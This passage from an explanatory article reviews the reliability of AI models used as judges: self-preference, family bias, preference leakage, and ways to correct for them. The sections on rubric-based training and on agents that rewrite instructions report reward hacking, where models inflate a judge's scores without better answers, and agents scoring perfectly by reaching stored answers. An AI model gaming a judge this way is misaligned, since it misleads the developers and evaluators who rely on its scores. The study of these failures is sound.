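Tools also can't supply the standard for a correct answer. Running the project's tests would settle most of the verdicts in Li's study of software fixes, but the software's maintainers wrote those tests. A judge that wrote its own tests could misread the bug report the same way the agent did. In another part of the study, judges saw customer service agents' full conversations, including the company's policy and the results of every database request. One judge still reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's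 scoring ignored.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some developers fine-tune a judge by training an existing model further on examples of good verdicts. A small fine-tuned judge can match a larger general-purpose one, but newer models soon replace those that wrote the answers in its training data.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on weaker models' answers grade answers from stronger models. They trained nine judges, using three open-weight models and three training methods, on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Each judge then had to pick the correct answer from pairs shown in both orders. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50% of the problems,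 than on answers from the older models. Training on the newer models' answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The newer answers were probably both harder to judge and less familiar. Unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy, since eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older ones, by at most 3.4 points. New questions often lowered accuracy more than new models did. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that weren't in their training data than on questions that were.

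Singh and colleagues recommend retraining judges on current models' answers. Retraining was easy in their study because the problems had known solutions. For legal advice or research reports, experts would first have to grade the new answers, which is the work the judge was meant to save them.

### A benchmark that kept its human graders

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used experts to grade models on 413 business decisions set in Europe. The tasks were written by 47 professionals from cases they had worked on, and whoever wrote a task also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good response must do. Two experts graded every response from six models, using the checklist and a general rubric with scores from 1 to 5, which took more than 4,000 hours. A model solved a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the rubric. The best model, Fable 5,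 solved 56.9% of the tasks.

The researchers then had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the same responses:

| Model | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
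| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, even though it is probably weaker than Fable 5. It didn't have to answer the questions itself, and the experts had already put much of the necessary knowledge into the checklists. Its absolute scores were less reliable. It spread the models too far apart on the rubric and gave all of them lower checklist scores than the experts did, by up to 10.6 points. Someone could have used the judge to choose between these models, but its scores would have misled them about how close the models come to a professional standard.

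In a study by Arnal and colleagues, the judge's rankings agreed better with an individual expert's (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). The researchers' conclusion that human grading is still unmatched for this kind of work is therefore stronger than their evidence supports. They attribute the judge's higher agreement to its more extreme scores, but Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores wouldn't raise it. A more likely explanation is that the judge grades more consistently than one person does.

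The gap between models and people may also be smaller than it looks. Expert-written responses solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, but the same experts had also written the tasks and checklists. Each task had been revised, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of its checklist according to a model judge, which favours requirements that models tend to miss.

Human grading is also hard to extend to new models. Grading six responses to one task took an expert about five hours, and a different group of experts would give somewhat different scores. Arnal and colleagues expect that adding newer models will eventually require repeating the whole study, as the original graders become unavailable.

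## Judges related to the models they grade, or used to train them

A judge may know enough to grade an answer and still favour the model that wrote it. A judge is independent of the models it grades if its errors don't depend on which of them wrote the answer. A strict judge can be independent, as long as it is equally strict with every model. A judge may not be independent because it prefers its own answers or those of closely related models, because a graded model was trained on text from the judge's model family, or because a developer trained a graded model to get higher scores from the judge.

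### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models comparing summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognize their own writing. Early tests like this didn't establish whether the preferred text was better. A strong model often writes better answers than the models it is compared with, so it should often prefer its own.

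One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

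where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the position a judge gives its own answer and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average position the other seven judges give that same answer. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to the top than the others did.

| Model | Average position, all judges | Positions gained from its own judge | Rivals it beat in its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
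| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column alone would be misleading. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen3.8 27B usually ranked itself near the bottom, though slightly higher than the other judges did.

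Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have correctly identified some merits that the other judges missed. But the eight judges can't all be right. In any single ranking, the answers beat half of their rivals on average, because each win is another answer's loss. The figures in the last column average 65%, so at least some of the judges overrate their own answers.

The obvious safeguards hardly reduced self-preference. The effect was 1.26 positions when the judges ranked answers without a rubric. It was 1.24 with the models' names hidden and 1.15 with them revealed, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

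Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria have objectively right verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on criteria that a program could also check, such as passing a software test. For criteria that the answers failed, it compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was wrong in only 3% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio may rest on few errors. On simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

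A judge could pass its own faulty code without preferring it, because it misreads the problem when grading just as it did when writing the code. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this using questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is bad at grading that question rather than biased toward its own answer.

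The baseline accounted for most of the measured self-preference, with only 10.4% exceeding it over 37,448 comparisons. When the researchers repeated the 2024 news experiment, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. Some larger models still favoured themselves. On MMLU questions, for example, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23 points more often than for other models'.

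All these models are old, and the baseline would hide a preference for relatives if the replacement answers came from the judge's own family. The finding is more useful for explaining the bias than for correcting a leaderboard. A judge grades worst on the questions it got wrong, and all of its own mistakes are on those questions, so its own model benefits most from this weakness.

Self-preference isn't universal. Chae and colleagues had language models rate story ideas and found no self-preference after accounting for the quality of the ideas and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good ideas from bad.

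Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open-weight models, with no judge grading its own answers. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers showed that each family had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points with its own judge. The advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality didn't reduce the effect. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and the others, gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

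Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for related models. Each word or word fragment in a relative's text was about twice as predictable to the judges as in other text, and accounting for predictability reduced the preference by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model could gain the same advantage by learning to write like the judge.

### Models trained on a judge's writing

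Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related one then serves as the judge, the smaller model may get extra credit for picking up the larger model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, was trained on each set of answers. Two copies' teachers then both judged which copy gave the better answers. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher and 40% with the other, its average is 50% and its score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

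For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was almost exactly zero, so the effect isn't inevitable. Those two judges may simply have liked the same features. Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair varied the link between the teacher and the judge:

| Link between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
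| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for an auditor, because the judge's influence remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. Developers rarely disclose all the sources of their training data, so a judge from another company may still have been used to train the model it grades.

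The score also depended on how the small model learned. It was 23.6% when the model imitated the judge's answers and 5.2% when it learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' writing, although a small classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. Much of the leakage came from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

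The evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models, which the researchers count as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

### When the score becomes the target

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

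$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Training a model on a judge's scores can raise those scores by improving the model's answers or by increasing the bias in the scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when the bias grows but the answers don't improve.

The judge used earlier to explain calibration, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, shows how this can happen. Suppose it grades 1,000 answers, half of them good. Among the bad answers, 100 have a polish that the judge always mistakes for quality. Training then makes polish more common without making any more answers good:

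| Kind of answer | Before training | Passed | After training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 450 | 500 | 450 |
| Bad and plain | 400 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Bad but polished | 100 | 100 | 420 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 880 |

The pass rate rises from 60% to 88%, while the true accuracy stays at 50%. The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.14 because the bad answers it grades are now different. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates from a calibration set gathered before training would make the accuracy estimate worse, giving (0.88 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 97%.

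*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in a small Qwen model trained on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B provided the rewards. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no part in the training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and gpt-oss-120B on 92%.

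With GPT-4o mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Part of that rise could have occurred because real improvements were running out, leaving mostly mistakes among the newly credited criteria. With gpt-oss-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

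The rubric was a separate problem that a better judge didn't solve. After medical training with gpt-oss-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for penalizing errors or unwanted content.

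The panel's models agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as people agree with each other, but nobody asked doctors which complete answers they preferred. The models' preference for the untrained version is therefore strong evidence that the rubric omitted something, and weaker evidence that the training made the answers worse for patients.

In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini again supplied the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stricter outside judge. On difficult medical questions, the score GPT-4o mini gave rose to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness could explain the gap between the judges, but not why their scores moved in opposite directions. Both studies involved Scale AI and used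 the same weak judge, so their results are not fully independent.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A judge's score can become a target even when the model itself doesn't change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Nine of the ten test sets covered legal and commercial documents.

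In one case, the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects in the documents. In another, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases because they had access to stored answers, and 68.1% without that access. In a third, an incorrect reference label led the system to delete correct tax rules from an agent's instructions because the rules made the agent disagree with the label.

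Tuning a judge on a few examples can also overstate how well it matches reference scores. Wahi's team adjusted a judge of software quality until it matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%. Engineers had scored the original 15, but a model had scored the other 39, so part of the drop may come from the different source of the scores.

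Wahi's report is a practitioner's account based on single runs with one family of models and private data. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

### What the remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another developer. This prevents a model from grading itself, but it doesn't prevent leakage through undisclosed training data. Models from different developers may also share preferences that people don't have. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model judges preferred sections of academic papers written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Rubrics tuned on expert writing reversed this preference on new papers. The experiment assumes the expert's version is better, which is usually reasonable but not always true.

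A mixed panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Its value depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, using the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

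On Kohli's two other main datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team can't know which judge is best without human labels, so a panel can still protect the team from choosing a bad one. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations for labelling products. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding another version of the same model.

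Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. A benchmark could exclude each model's relatives from the panel that grades it, but then different models would face different panels, and the benchmark's designers would have to correct for differences in the panels' strictness. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even a unanimous panel may disagree with people.

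Developers can also hide some of the criteria during training. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. For their largest model, this raised the outside judge's scores late in training by 1 to 2 points on medical questions and by 6 to 7 on science questions, but the science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. The removed criteria returned at later steps, and the same weak judge applied all of them. Criteria never used in training are a better test, but they don't reveal errors the judge makes on both hidden and visible criteria.

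Checks written in ordinary code aren't swayed by style, and they suit facts such as whether a program runs or a date is correct. They can't decide whether legal advice is sound, and they have errors too. In one of Wahi's early systems, a faulty rewrite stopped the judge from returning usable scores. The software silently replaced each missing score with a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the system selected the broken version as the best.

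Wahi now lets code checks overrule a model reviewer and retests every accepted change. Six of the 13 changes that the safeguards blocked or reversed had passed the reviewer but lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. On the largest test set, scores rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for improvement and 10.5 points on 19 cases kept separate. The similar gains are some evidence against overfitting to particular cases, but they can't rule out a bias in the judge that affects both groups.

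New human labels reveal the judge's errors directly. In the polished-answer example, people who labelled a random 100 answers after training would find about 50 good ones, which would show that the judge's 88% was far too high. Human labels can also reduce the bias caused by leakage. When Li and colleagues used a separate labelled set to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, its net bias towards its students' answers fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Telling GPT-4 in the prompt to avoid the bias didn't help.

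These corrections last only until the next round of training changes the answers. Developers can also end up optimizing for the labels. If a developer tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one people rated highest on a small sample, part of its lead will be luck. Labelling a new sample after the choice gives a fairer estimate.
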